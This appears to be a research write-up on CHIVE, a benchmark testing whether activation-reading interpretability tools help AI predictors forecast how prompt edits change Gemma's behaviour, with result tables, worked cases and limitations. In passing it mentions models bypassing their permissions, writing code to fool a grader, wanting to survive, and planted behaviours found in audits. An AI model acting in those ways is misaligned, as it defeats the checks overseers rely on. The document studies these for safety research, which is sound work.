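The researchers used CHIVE to test three tools for reading a model's internal activations. Activation oracles answer questions about the activations, natural-language autoencoders describe them in words, and sparse autoencoders list the features they contain. An AI agent read each conversation and estimated the probability that an item was true, once without tools and once with each tool. It could use the tool up to five times per item. The table gives AUROC for 1,294 items about Gemma.

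| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 81.4% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| With activation oracle | 81.0% | 81.0% | 78.4% |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 80.8% | 81.2% | 65.4% |
| With sparse autoencoder | 81.2% | 80.9% | 74.6% |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with a second target model, with more tool calls, and with all 4,433 items from before the researchers filtered them for quality.

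The tools did affect the predictors' verdicts. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's verdict on 16% of true items and 10% of false ones, mostly toward "this edit will have no effect". Opus's accuracy therefore fell from 73% to 63% on true items and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. The tool's output usually described both the edited feature and the behavior, but it included an explicit causal link between them for only 3 of the 479 true items checked.

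In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, a video platform, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and wrongly expected that changing the default would make no difference.

Similar tools had helped investigators find planted behaviors, including in AuditBench. The researchers attribute this to the readable traces left by narrow training. Natural behaviors often depend on something already visible in the prompt, so methods may rank differently on them than on planted behaviors.

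### Limits of the CHIVE test

The researchers call their test a proxy because anyone who can run the model can try the edit, whereas developers most need interpretability tools where no such check exists. The researchers let the predictors read activations but not change them, which excluded methods such as activation patching. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, since some results may be unpredictable without running the experiment.

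The behaviors were fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in stories. Tools might do better on behaviors like writing code to fool a grader, which may have a clearer representation inside the model. The selection also favored large effects with a concrete cause, and a filter for concreteness removed one-third to two-thirds of the items. As a result, it underrepresents behaviors with several weak causes, which experts may be more likely to dispute.

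In their post on *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers consider how the result applies to Anthropic's published safety assessments. These assessments sometimes use interpretability tools to support statements about a model's view of its actions, for example that it saw bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it seen this as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. The researchers still value the tools as evidence about internal states but recommend treating causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

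### Disputes that prompt edits cannot settle

The main gap is that CHIVE's experiments change only the prompt. They could measure how much the Nerdy prompt increases goblin mentions in ChatGPT, but they could not test whether the Nerdy reward taught the model the habit.

In one published case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The developers of the natural-language autoencoder traced this to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. When the CHIVE researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 only a description of the behavior, its first three guesses included this cause in six of ten attempts. So a model can sometimes guess a training cause from a description of the behavior, but editing prompts would not confirm the guess.

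This kind of test can help resolve some disputes about goals. An edit can separate two dispositions if they predict different responses, as in the proposed experiment on Model M with users who hope a test will fail. But a model that wants to survive and a model that plays the role of such an AI might respond identically to every prompt anyone tries. A method could then predict every response correctly without showing which explanation is right.

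For disputes about training, maintainers could use each method to forecast the results of retraining, such as how often a copy of the model trained without the Nerdy reward mentions goblins. But the developer would have to do at least one training run to get each result.
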